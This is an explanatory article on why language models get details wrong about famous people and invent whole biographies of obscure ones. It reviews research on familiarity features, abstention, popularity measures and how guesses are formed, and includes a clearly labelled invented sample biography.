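# Plausible errors about famous people and invented biographies of obscure ones in language models

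## What are the two kinds of error?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes write false things about people. The kind of error tends to depend on how famous the person is. A model will often get one detail about a well-known person wrong in a way that fits everything else about them. For example, it may give the right country, profession and decade but the wrong city of birth. This is a profile-consistent error. If the person is obscure, the model may make up their whole life, which is a wholesale invention.

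When a model states something false as if it were fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination or, less often, a confabulation. Confabulation is a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give without meaning to deceive. Researchers have not settled on definitions for either word. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve "confabulation" for wrong answers that no rewording of the question corrects. Most of the literature does not make this distinction, and here the two words mean the same thing.

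### How a model comes to state a fact

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, outputs one token, and repeats. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, when developers adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody labels the sentences in that text as true or false. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular date can only guess it.

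Language models do learn many facts. Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). The model stores facts as learned associations rather than as a table of triples, so "Barack Obama" followed by "was born in the city of" makes "Honolulu" a likely next word. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes this recall in three steps, following earlier work by Mor Geva and colleagues. A model passes text through a stack of layers. The early layers build a representation of the subject, a long list of numbers that encodes various attributes of Obama. The middle layers carry this information from the name to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. The upper layers pick out the attribute that the relation calls for. None of these steps checks whether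 the attribute is correct, so the same process can also produce a wrong one.

Pretraining also gives a model no reason to stop when it has no associations with a name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". The model did not recognise the name, but it continued with "pickleball" and a short description of the game. When they asked the same question in the chat format, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The difference comes from later training, in which developers teach the model to act as an assistant that sometimes declines to answer.

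A model abstains when it declines to answer or says it does not know, and models differ widely in how often they do this. OpenAI published figures for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The two models gave about the same number of correct answers, so they differed mainly in how often they abstained instead of giving a wrong answer.

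### Two wrong birthplaces

Cheang and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of error with two examples. A model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", and "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

Obama was born in Honolulu but built his political career in Chicago, and his name and the city's occur together in a lot of text. A model that gives Chicago as his birthplace is drawing on that real association. The model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston in the example, but it has learned that a sentence of this form ends with a city, so it supplies a plausible one, Portland.

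Both sentences are short, grammatical and expressed without doubt, and both name a plausible American city, but the model produced them differently. If Angela Merkel's name replaced Obama's, "Chicago" would almost certainly disappear, whereas "Portland" might well remain if another unknown name replaced Brenda Johnston's. Cheang and colleagues test this intuition by cutting off the model's access to the subject's name and measuring how far its predictions shift. They call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depends strongly on the subject, and an unassociated hallucination if it depends little on the subject and mostly on the wording of the question.

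The birthplaces are only illustrations. The experiments covered four relations (father, mother, spouse and date of birth) and left out places because a correct answer to "where" could be a city, a state or a country.

"Profile-consistent" describes the content of an error, while "associated" describes the process that led to it. The error "Chicago" is both, but a wrong birth date for Obama in the early 1960s would fit his profile however the model arrived at it. "Portland" is only one invented detail. If someone asks for Brenda Johnston's life story, a model that does not abstain will make up a school, a career and perhaps a few awards in the same way.

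### Fame and the link to the subject

How famous the subject is and how the error relates to the subject are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Obama and Brenda Johnston differ on both. They make a clear contrast but a slightly misleading one, because the other two combinations also occur.

A model's wrong answer about a well-known subject can have little connection to that subject. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked models who directed various films. Some wrong answers were people linked to the film, such as its producer, but others were just directors better known than the right one. The films that ChatGPT got wrong were not obscure, since they had pages in a median of 18 language editions of Wikipedia.

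Errors about little-known people can still relate closely to them. The computer scientist Adam Kalai is respected in machine learning but not widely known outside it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", while DeepSeek and Llama gave different titles, with different universities and years. None had the right title or year, but all three titles belong to his field. When the researchers asked DeepSeek three times for his birthday, and to respond only if it knew, it gave dates in July, June and January. His birthday is in autumn. A model can therefore make both kinds of error about the same person, depending on the question.

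| | The wrong answer draws on the subject | The wrong answer has little to do with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-known subject** | Barack Obama was born in Chicago (Cheang and colleagues) | A film's director is a more famous director with no link to the film (Ni and colleagues) |
| **Little-known subject** | Adam Kalai's dissertation has an invented title in the right field (Kalai and colleagues) | Brenda Johnston was born in Portland (Cheang and colleagues) |

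The lower left cell contains more cases than one might expect. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reports that in May 2024 GPT-4o had learned that Hackergame, a hacking contest run by a student group at a Chinese university, existed, but it invented the names of the contest's challenges. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, also found that models can often guess some facts, such as nationality, from the subject's name. When such a guess is wrong, the error depends on the name even though the model has learned nothing about the person.

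Neither axis of the table shows whether the model has the right answer stored. A model can recognise Obama without having "Honolulu" stored as his birthplace. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) use a different two-by-two table, which sorts errors by whether the model holds the correct answer and by how certain it is of the wrong one. They first found questions that three small models answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then put the same questions in other prompts with the same meaning. The models now got some of the questions wrong, in some cases with high certainty. A model that outputs "Chicago" may therefore lack the right city, or may have it and fail to produce it.

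### How researchers measure fame

Explaining a model's errors ideally requires knowing how often a name appeared in its training text and how often it appeared with the right answer. Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy rises with the count. But this counting takes a lot of computation, and outsiders cannot do it for most commercial models because the companies do not release the training text.

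Mallen and colleagues therefore used a substitute that anyone can easily look up, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Many later papers do the same. Ni and colleagues count the language editions of Wikipedia that cover a subject, and *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views with article length, links and several other statistics. These measures are all called popularity.

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares page views with mentions in the training text of the OLMo models, which their developers publish in full, some 7.4 trillion tokens. For people, the rank correlation between the two was 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This overstates how closely page views track mentions, because the sample combined the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned people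 out of 5,000, and a measure that only told those two groups apart would already score 0.75. Among the 200 most-mentioned people the correlation was 0.56. Among the 200 least-mentioned it was 0.003, which is effectively no relation, even allowing for the tendency of correlations to shrink within a narrow range.

Page views separate famous people from obscure ones quite well, but they are nearly useless for ranking obscure people. They are good enough for comparing Obama with Brenda Johnston, but this weakness makes it hard to find the level of fame below which a model runs out of knowledge and starts inventing.

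Other comparisons have mixed results. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with the probability that 22 models assign to names, which is a rough measure of how familiar the models are with each name. It reports an average correlation of 0.70, with a range from 0.51 to 0.85. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares page views with how often names occur in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and finds a correlation of only 0.35.

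Part of that gap may come from how mentions are counted, since a search for a name misses every indirect mention. An article on the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, will often call them "Buffalo" or "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) annotated such mentions throughout the English Wikipedia and trained small models on the annotated text. The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer tracked the models' accuracy better than page views did.

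Fame within a profession is no better at predicting how a model will respond. Li found that a leading model can give entirely different responses about two researchers with similar citation counts. It tends to recognise researchers whose work had broad impact, but often not those whose citations are spread over many incremental papers.

### What "harder to catch" can mean

Whether profile-consistent errors are harder to catch than inventions depends on who, or what, is doing the catching.

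Someone who reads a chatbot's answer without looking anything up has only the answer and their own knowledge to go on, so an error is harder to catch if it is less likely to make them suspicious. Kim and colleagues argue that a confidently worded error gives the reader no cue to check. The Chicago and Portland errors are worded with equal confidence, so any difference in how hard they are to catch has to come from what the reader already knows about the person.

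A detector is software that flags answers that are likely to be wrong, without consulting outside sources. It may use the probability the model assigned to its answer, the activity inside the model, or the agreement between several answers to the same question. An error is harder for a detector to catch if these signals look like those of a correct answer, regardless of how the error reads to a person.

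*HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into types for training detectors, distinguishes errors that contradict established knowledge from fabrications that nobody can verify either way. "Obama was born in Chicago" is a contradiction, and a checker, whether a person or a program, can refute it with any encyclopedia. "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland" is harder to check, because there may be dozens of women with that name and no article about any of them. A checker who searches and finds nothing can call the sentence unsupported, but cannot show that it is false.

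## Why does a model answer when it does not know the detail?

In the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays. When asked for a paper by a famous researcher, it named one he did not write. The leading explanation is that the assistant declines to answer by default, and that recognising a name switches this default off. The model may therefore answer a question about a familiar name even when it lacks the particular fact.

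Lindsey and colleagues reached this explanation by tracing activity inside the model, which Anthropic released in October 2024. An artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so neurons are hard to interpret individually. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a phrase, a sentiment or a step in an argument.

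For each prompt, the researchers graphed how features raised and lowered one another as the model produced the next token. The graph describes a substitute model that copies the real one imperfectly, so they treated it as a set of hypotheses. They tested these by turning features up or down in Claude itself and reading what it wrote.

### Four questions to Claude

When Claude began its apology in the Michael Batkin example, features that respond to sports were pushing it towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect and pushed it towards "I apologize". These "can't answer" features are active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks information. They receive input directly from features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and an assistant, so Lindsey and colleagues think they are on by default.

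A group of "unknown name" features also makes the model less likely to answer. They receive input from the pieces of Batkin's name and from a feature for first names in general, so they too seem to switch on for any name unless something stops them. The bare text that Claude completed with "pickleball" contains no exchange with an assistant, which fits this account.

Claude correctly answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Features specific to Jordan activated two other groups, which the researchers named "known entity" and "known answer" features. These groups suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or silent.

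If that account is right, turning up the "known" features should make Claude answer the question about Batkin. It did, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning down the "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt had a less clear effect. The prompt asked for a single word, and Claude sometimes replied "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Josh Batson is a researcher at Anthropic who co-wrote the study. When a user asked for one paper he had written, Claude replied that it could not confidently name any. As with Batkin, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were inactive. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, Claude made up an answer, and the effect grew as they strengthened them further.

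Andrej Karpathy is much better known than Batson. When asked the same question about him, Claude answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a landmark deep learning paper that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote. The error is profile-consistent because deep learning is Karpathy's own field.

Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they were suppressing the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups. When the researchers substantially reduced the activity of these "known" features, the reluctance returned and Claude eventually declined to answer. "Known answer" is therefore a misleading name for some of them, since they were active when Claude gave a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that Claude recognised Karpathy's name but did not know any of his papers. A single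 wrong answer cannot establish that Claude did not know any, because a model can have the right answer stored and still fail to produce it.

Turning up the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Claude decline to answer. Most of the effects appeared only when features were set far above their normal levels, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes. The Karpathy case is good evidence that recognizing a name can override one small model's tendency to decline, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

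### The same pattern in open models

The Claude study followed up a larger experiment by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of Google models that anyone can download and inspect. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and discarded the rest.

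They then looked at the model's activity on the last token of each name. For every feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on known subjects than on unknown ones, or the reverse, and looked for the features that differed most across all four types of subject. The best known-entity feature in the smaller model responds to Michael Jordan, "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta.

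To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 100 questions about unknown subjects. Without intervention, the model abstained on some questions of each of the four types. Raising the unknown-entity feature made it abstain almost 100% of the time on every type, and also made it decline to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Removing that feature's direction from the model's parameters made it abstain much less.

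Raising the known-entity feature, the closer parallel to fame, reduced abstention only slightly. In one case, the model had declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. After the intervention, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

The features also affect recall. The parts of the model that carry a subject's attributes to the end of the sentence draw more heavily on names the model recognises. Increasing the unknown-entity feature's activation weakened this transfer, even for known subjects. An unfamiliar name can therefore make the model both less likely to answer and less able to retrieve anything.

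Ferrando and colleagues identified the features in the pretrained-only version of Gemma, yet adjusting them also changed the behaviour of the chat version. Chat training seems to have put an existing familiarity signal to a new use. However, the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama, and the interventions were large, each adding a change about twice the size of the model's internal state at that point. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder separately found internal directions associated with making up facts about unknown subjects and used them to alter a model's behaviour.

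### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

In these experiments, the model may know only some details about a known entity. A basketball player counts as known once the model gets two attributes right, even if it gets a third wrong.

Word order also matters. The model processes text from left to right, so in "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", a feature that is active at the end of the title cannot depend on the words "was directed by". It can reflect how familiar the film is, but not whether the user will ask for the director, the composer or the year.

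In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured language models' familiarity with people and their factual knowledge about the same people. The study used four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked each model "Who is…?" about 42 famous Polish athletes, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 obscure ones and 42 with invented names.

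A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity from before they began to answer separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly at every model size. It scored between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 means that every famous name ranks above every invented one and 0.5 is chance. A cruder measure of how concentrated the activity was also separated famous athletes from real, obscure ones, which suggests that the difference is not just that invented names look odd.

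The answers were much worse. Brzezinka collected five one-sentence answers about each famous athlete and had another model grade them.

| Size of Bielik model (parameters) | Famous athletes with all five answers fully correct | Famous athletes answered correctly under lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
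| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict grading exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it marked some answers wrong only for hitting the length limit. Even under the lenient grading, the smallest model recognised nearly all the athletes but was right about only six. Small models mostly failed by identifying the person correctly but adding false achievements that fit the person's profile. For example, one plainly recognised the name of Lewandowski, who is very famous, but gave him a world championship title he never won.

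In the Bielik results, the models declined twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. The results show how wide the gap can be, but they do not show that recognizing a person removes a model's reluctance to answer, because these models showed hardly any reluctance in the first place.

A model that declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people may still guess about famous ones. Someone like Karpathy or Lewandowski is familiar because text mentions him constantly, but that text need not repeat every fact about him. If familiarity with the name lifts the model's reluctance to answer, it does so for all questions about that person, including those the model cannot answer. As far as its answers show, Claude had no usable paper for either Batson or Karpathy, but it admitted this only for Batson, the less famous of the two.

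### Do models really use these signals?

It is easier to show that a model's internal activity differs between familiar and unfamiliar names than to show that this activity determines whether the model answers. Most of the evidence so far comes from setting features to extreme values, and a large enough change may cause behaviour that the feature does not normally control.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had identified in the smaller Gemma. They first repeated the original intervention on 400 questions about unknown subjects, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its natural range, only on the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Setting the feature far outside its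 natural range at the same token raised abstention by 12 points.

In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown subjects and swapped each feature's natural value between the two. If a feature accounted for the model's greater tendency to decline questions about unknown subjects, giving a known subject the value from an unknown one should have made the model equally likely to decline. Swapping the unknown-entity feature reproduced about 12% of the difference and swapping the known-entity feature about 5%, and neither result was clearly different from zero.

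This is strong evidence against treating either feature as the switch, but familiarity might still matter in a form that a single feature does not capture. Che and Li therefore repeated the swap with a broader signal, the average difference in the model's whole internal state between known and unknown names. When they gave unknown names the value of known ones, 61% of the extra abstention disappeared in Gemma, but only 7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The change applied to a single token, and other parts of Llama may carry the same information and make up for it.

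The clearest demonstration of control comes from a newer Gemma model, Gemma-4-12B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used the same sets of Polish athletes to find a familiarity direction inside the model, again by taking the average difference between known and unfamiliar names. Pushing the model towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" cut abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for them instead.

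These pushes were gentler than the ones in the 2025 experiments. By the study's formula, the push that ended abstention was about an eighth of the size of the model's internal state, although it applied to every token, not just the name. Random pushes of the same size never produced abstention and often turned the output into nonsense. Results without any intervention hinted at the same relationship, since the famous athletes Gemma declined to describe tended to be those with the weakest familiarity signal. Brzezinka does not conclude that the model's ordinary decision depends on this signal, because the experiment did not test that directly.

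Two other attempts to use a model's recognition of a subject to control its answers failed. In one, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the smaller Gemma 2 about real subjects and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model's internal activity separated the two groups perfectly. But when the researchers shifted that activity along the average difference between the groups, the model abstained less and fabricated more.

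Galeone and colleagues also found that a direction for detecting invented subjects lay at about 83 degrees to the direction that produces abstention, so the two were almost perpendicular. This is only weak evidence that detection cannot control abstention, because they also found that the angle does not predict which behaviours a researcher can steer. In Gemma-4-12B, the familiarity direction was also nearly perpendicular to a direction for abstention, yet it controlled abstention completely.

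The other failure came from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a feature in it that distinguishes known from unknown subjects fairly well, scoring 0.81 on the scale described above, but adjusting that feature did not help the model abstain at the right times. Removing 200 features together raised wrong answers about known subjects from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to none.

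Researchers have found a signal of familiarity in all of these models, but how strongly it affects the decision to answer varies among them. The individual features they first identified seem to indicate familiarity rather than control that decision.

### Is abstaining always the default?

The explanation from Claude also assumes that there is a default reluctance for recognition to suppress. Some models do not seem to have one.

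In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. The model abstained on 147, all about events after the end of its training data, and nearly all of these responses opened with a phrase about its "knowledge cutoff". It never abstained on obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, Rod Steiger won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, but the model confidently named someone else.

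Kazei searched 32,768 features for anything that marks a made-up answer and found nothing convincing. Kazei did find a feature for the opening words of an abstention, and turning it up made the model begin its reply that way. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default, the reverse of the account for Claude. The search covered one set of features at one point in the network, so it could have missed a subtler signal, but the record of when the model abstained also supports this conclusion.

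The default probably depends on the training that follows pretraining. Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, and Kazei groups it with Claude and Gemma based on this behaviour rather than a map of its features. The grouping fits what the developers have published. Meta describes a training stage that teaches Llama 3 to decline questions it tends to get wrong, and the report on Qwen3 describes nothing similar.

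Brzezinka compares the largest models from four families and shows how much this training matters for questions about people. Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM, another Polish family, gave 1,600 answers each and never abstained, although their internal activity distinguished real subjects from invented ones. Gemma-4-12B declined to answer 52% to 64% of the time about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time about cities. It seems to have learned caution about biographies more than a general check on its own knowledge.

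A model's tendency to abstain may arise too late in its computation to stop it from answering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model produced its first token, they compared the scores of its most likely answering word and its most likely abstaining word, and traced which components contributed to the difference. Components in the earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and later components reduced it, but often not enough to reverse it. On questions that had no answer, or whose accompanying text did not contain one, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the time on average.

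These results show that a model can fail to abstain without mistaking familiarity for knowledge, perhaps because the push to answer is stronger than the push to abstain. They do not test the effect of a famous name or rule out the account of Claude, in which features for naming a sport also competed with features for declining.

Recognition may be why Claude or Gemma guesses about Karpathy but declines to guess about Batson. A model that answers by default will guess about both, so fame doesn't affect whether it guesses, though it can still affect whether the guess is right and how well a wrong one fits the person.

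## Where do the wrong details come from?

Once a model has begun to answer, the wording of the question is usually enough for it to produce the right kind of answer, such as a person's name for a director or a city for a birthplace. The director or city it names depends on how strongly it associates each candidate with the subject, with the other words in the question, and with sentences of that form in general. If the model learned the right answer weakly or not at all, a wrong candidate will have a higher probability.

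As with Chicago and Portland, that candidate may be another detail connected with the subject. If the model has no information about the person, it may be a detail that is common among people in general or people with that sort of name.

### When a stronger association wins

One SimpleQA question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model instead named the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists.

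Wang and colleagues measured how closely two terms are connected by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one. The result is 0.0785 for "computer scientist" and the ACM, but only 0.0099 for "computer scientist" and the American Academy. Adve's name has almost no connection with either organization (0.0006 and 0.0002). The wrong answer therefore probably came from her profession, which the question mentions. It fits her profile because it would be a reasonable guess for almost any computer scientist. However, the researchers chose this case to illustrate their argument, and article counts can show only that the association was available for the model to learn.

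Experiments provide better evidence when they control how common each fact is. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) compares facts whose prompts share most of their words. The more common one fact is relative to the other, the more often the model answers the rarer fact's question with the common fact's answer, as if the few words that distinguish the two were missing. The error rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so raising the ratio from 2 to 4 adds as many errors as raising it from 50 to 100.

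"Chicago" as Obama's birthplace fits this pattern, since only the words "was born in" favour Honolulu.

### What the wrong answers have in common

Ni and colleagues put about 26,000 questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five smaller open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The questions were about who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. For each wrong answer, the researchers counted how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it and how many Wikipedia articles mention it together with the subject of the question. They then compared these counts with those for the right answer.

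Depending on the dataset, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, and 20% to 40% appeared with the subject in more articles than the right ones did. The results differ a lot between the three kinds of question.

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's accuracy | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Median language editions covering the right answer, where ChatGPT was wrong | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
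| Median language editions covering ChatGPT's wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct answers as a share of ChatGPT's wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |
| Five open models: wrong answer more popular than the right one | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| Five open models: wrong answer appears with the subject more often than the right one | 4.5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |

A preference for famous names can explain only some of ChatGPT's film errors, because many of the people it wrongly named as directors were obscure. The median wrong director had pages in 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the median right one.

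Association, as when a model names a film's producer as its director, doesn't fully explain the errors either. In the five open models, at most 10% of wrong directors appeared with the film more often than the right one did. In four of them, the median wrong director shared no Wikipedia article with the film.

This measure probably understates the role of association. A wrong name will rarely appear with a film in more articles than the right director's, since an article about a film usually names its director. Article counts also miss looser connections, such as a director who worked in the same country, genre and decade. Still, small models don't typically name the producer when they get a film's director wrong. Errors of that kind require a model to have learned something about the film, and ChatGPT, which got 94% of the directors right, had learned far more about these films than the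 other models had.

The birthplace results are weaker evidence for association than they might look. The wrong city often appeared with the player in more articles than the right one, but most of these players were obscure. The median player whose birthplace ChatGPT got wrong had pages in seven language editions, and only one article mentioned both the player and the right city. With counts that low, a big city can have a higher count than the right one by appearing with the player in just two articles.

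More likely, ChatGPT was guessing well-known cities. Its wrong answers had pages in a median of 186 language editions, against 75 for the right ones, and the same cities came up repeatedly. The 13% figure exaggerates the contrast with films and songs, because ChatGPT got 8,667 birthplaces wrong but only 828 directors and 436 performers, and repeats accumulate as a sample grows. That 13% also amounts to more than 1,100 different places, so the guesses leaned towards big cities but were not limited to a handful of them.

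### Guessing from the name

Made-up names show what a model does when it cannot have learned anything about a person. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues prompted three older models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, with such names. GPT-2 XL continued "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" with "Ukraine", and "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada".

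"Ukraine" and "Canada" have different origins. The researchers asked the model in which countries each name is common, and "Ukraine" was among its top ten answers for "Serok Nuvrome", so it probably came from how the name sounds. "Canada" was a likely continuation even when they replaced the name with "He" or "She", so it was a default for the sentence. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence, defaults like "Canada" became more likely and guesses based on the name became slightly less likely.

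A model can also mix in facts about someone else who shares part of the name. GPT-2 XL associated the made-up name Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, and Saynova and colleagues suspect that it drew on facts about the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer.

Names carry a lot of information about origin, so these guesses are often right. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), language models given only a name picked the correct nationality from 99 options up to 78% of the time. The best method in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) reached 81%, and it picked the correct world region from 14 options for 89% of names. So about two in five of its wrong nationalities were still in the right region.

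This kind of guess can override information in the prompt. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports that Mistral 7B, a small model, was told that a man named Li Wei lived in Russia but answered according to the name's cultural origin.

Wang and colleagues tested how much a name's associations matter by building them into the training data. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people and trained small models on half of them. They varied the probability that a person's surname determined an attribute such as birth city, and otherwise assigned the attribute at random. They then asked the models about people who were not in the training data. The stronger the link between surname and attribute, the more often the models' answers followed it.

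The researchers had trained the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, but a stronger link also made them less likely to do so. Models with up to a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. A name that suggests an answer can therefore prompt a guess even if the model has never come across the person.

*NameBERT* (2026) found little sign that GPT-4o falls back on English names when it gets a name wrong, even though so much training text is in English. On 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name, the model was right about a third of the time, and its wrong names had much the same mix of ethnic origins as the right ones. The study compared only the totals, so it does not show that each wrong name had the same origin as the name it replaced, but it suggests that the model used clues in the question instead of defaulting to the most common names overall.

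### Why a guess about a stranger can be confident

If a model knows how common each birthplace is but nothing about a particular person, its best prediction gives each city a probability equal to the share of people born there. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tested whether models do this.

Researchers trained small models on biographies of fictional people such as James Frida Zhu, who was born in Shanghai and had a degree in statistics. Each person had a unique name and six randomly assigned facts: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current city. No fact could be worked out from the others, so a model could reliably get one right only if it had learned that fact about that person.

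The models learned in three phases. They first picked up how common each value was, which happened quickly. Their performance then stalled while they developed the internal connections that carry information from a name to a fact. The length of this stall grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The models learned facts about individuals only after the stall ended.

The researchers also tested the models on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, their predictions about these people became worse than predictions based only on how common each value was. The models put too much probability on particular wrong answers.

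The researchers could see this from the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the right answer. Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. A model that gives each one a probability of 1% has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. If it instead puts half its probability on one city chosen at random and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss rises to about 5.2. Its loss is much lower in the one case in a hundred where it picks the right city, but slightly higher in the other 99.

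When a model that has learned about individuals is given a new name, it therefore answers somewhat as if it had learned that name, though with less confidence, rather than simply going back to general frequencies. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which of the learned people influence the guess. People with similar names are an obvious possibility, and the Schopenhauer example suggests they do.

The experiment shows that models can make confident guesses about unfamiliar people even when the training data contains no errors. It does not show how often a current assistant would guess like this, because these models had only 44 million parameters and nobody had trained them to abstain.

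### How an invented biography holds together

A model writes a biography one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. If a biography consists of sentences s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, its probability is

P(s₁ | name) × P(s₂ | name, s₁) × P(s₃ | name, s₁, s₂) × …

where the bar means "given". Once a false detail is in the text, it affects what follows in the same way as a true one. Here is a made-up example of what a model might write about Brenda Johnston:

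> Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, Oregon, in 1958. She studied biology at the University of Oregon and graduated in 1980. She then joined the state's Department of Fish and Wildlife, where she studied salmon in the Columbia River. Her findings led to tighter limits on fishing. In 1996 she won an award from the American Fisheries Society.

The model fills in the first sentence with default details. "Portland" then makes the University of Oregon more likely than the University of Florida, and a birth year of 1958 makes 1980 a likely graduation year. A biologist in Oregon might well work for the state's wildlife department, where she might well study salmon, and a salmon researcher might well win an award from a fisheries society. If the model had given her birthplace as Leeds, most of the rest would have been different.

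The model can produce this without planning the whole life. The city, the university, the department, the river and the society are all real, and they fit together as they would in a real person's life. Only their connection to Brenda Johnston is false. The details agree with one another because the model chose each one to fit the earlier ones, so their agreement is not evidence that any of them is true of her.

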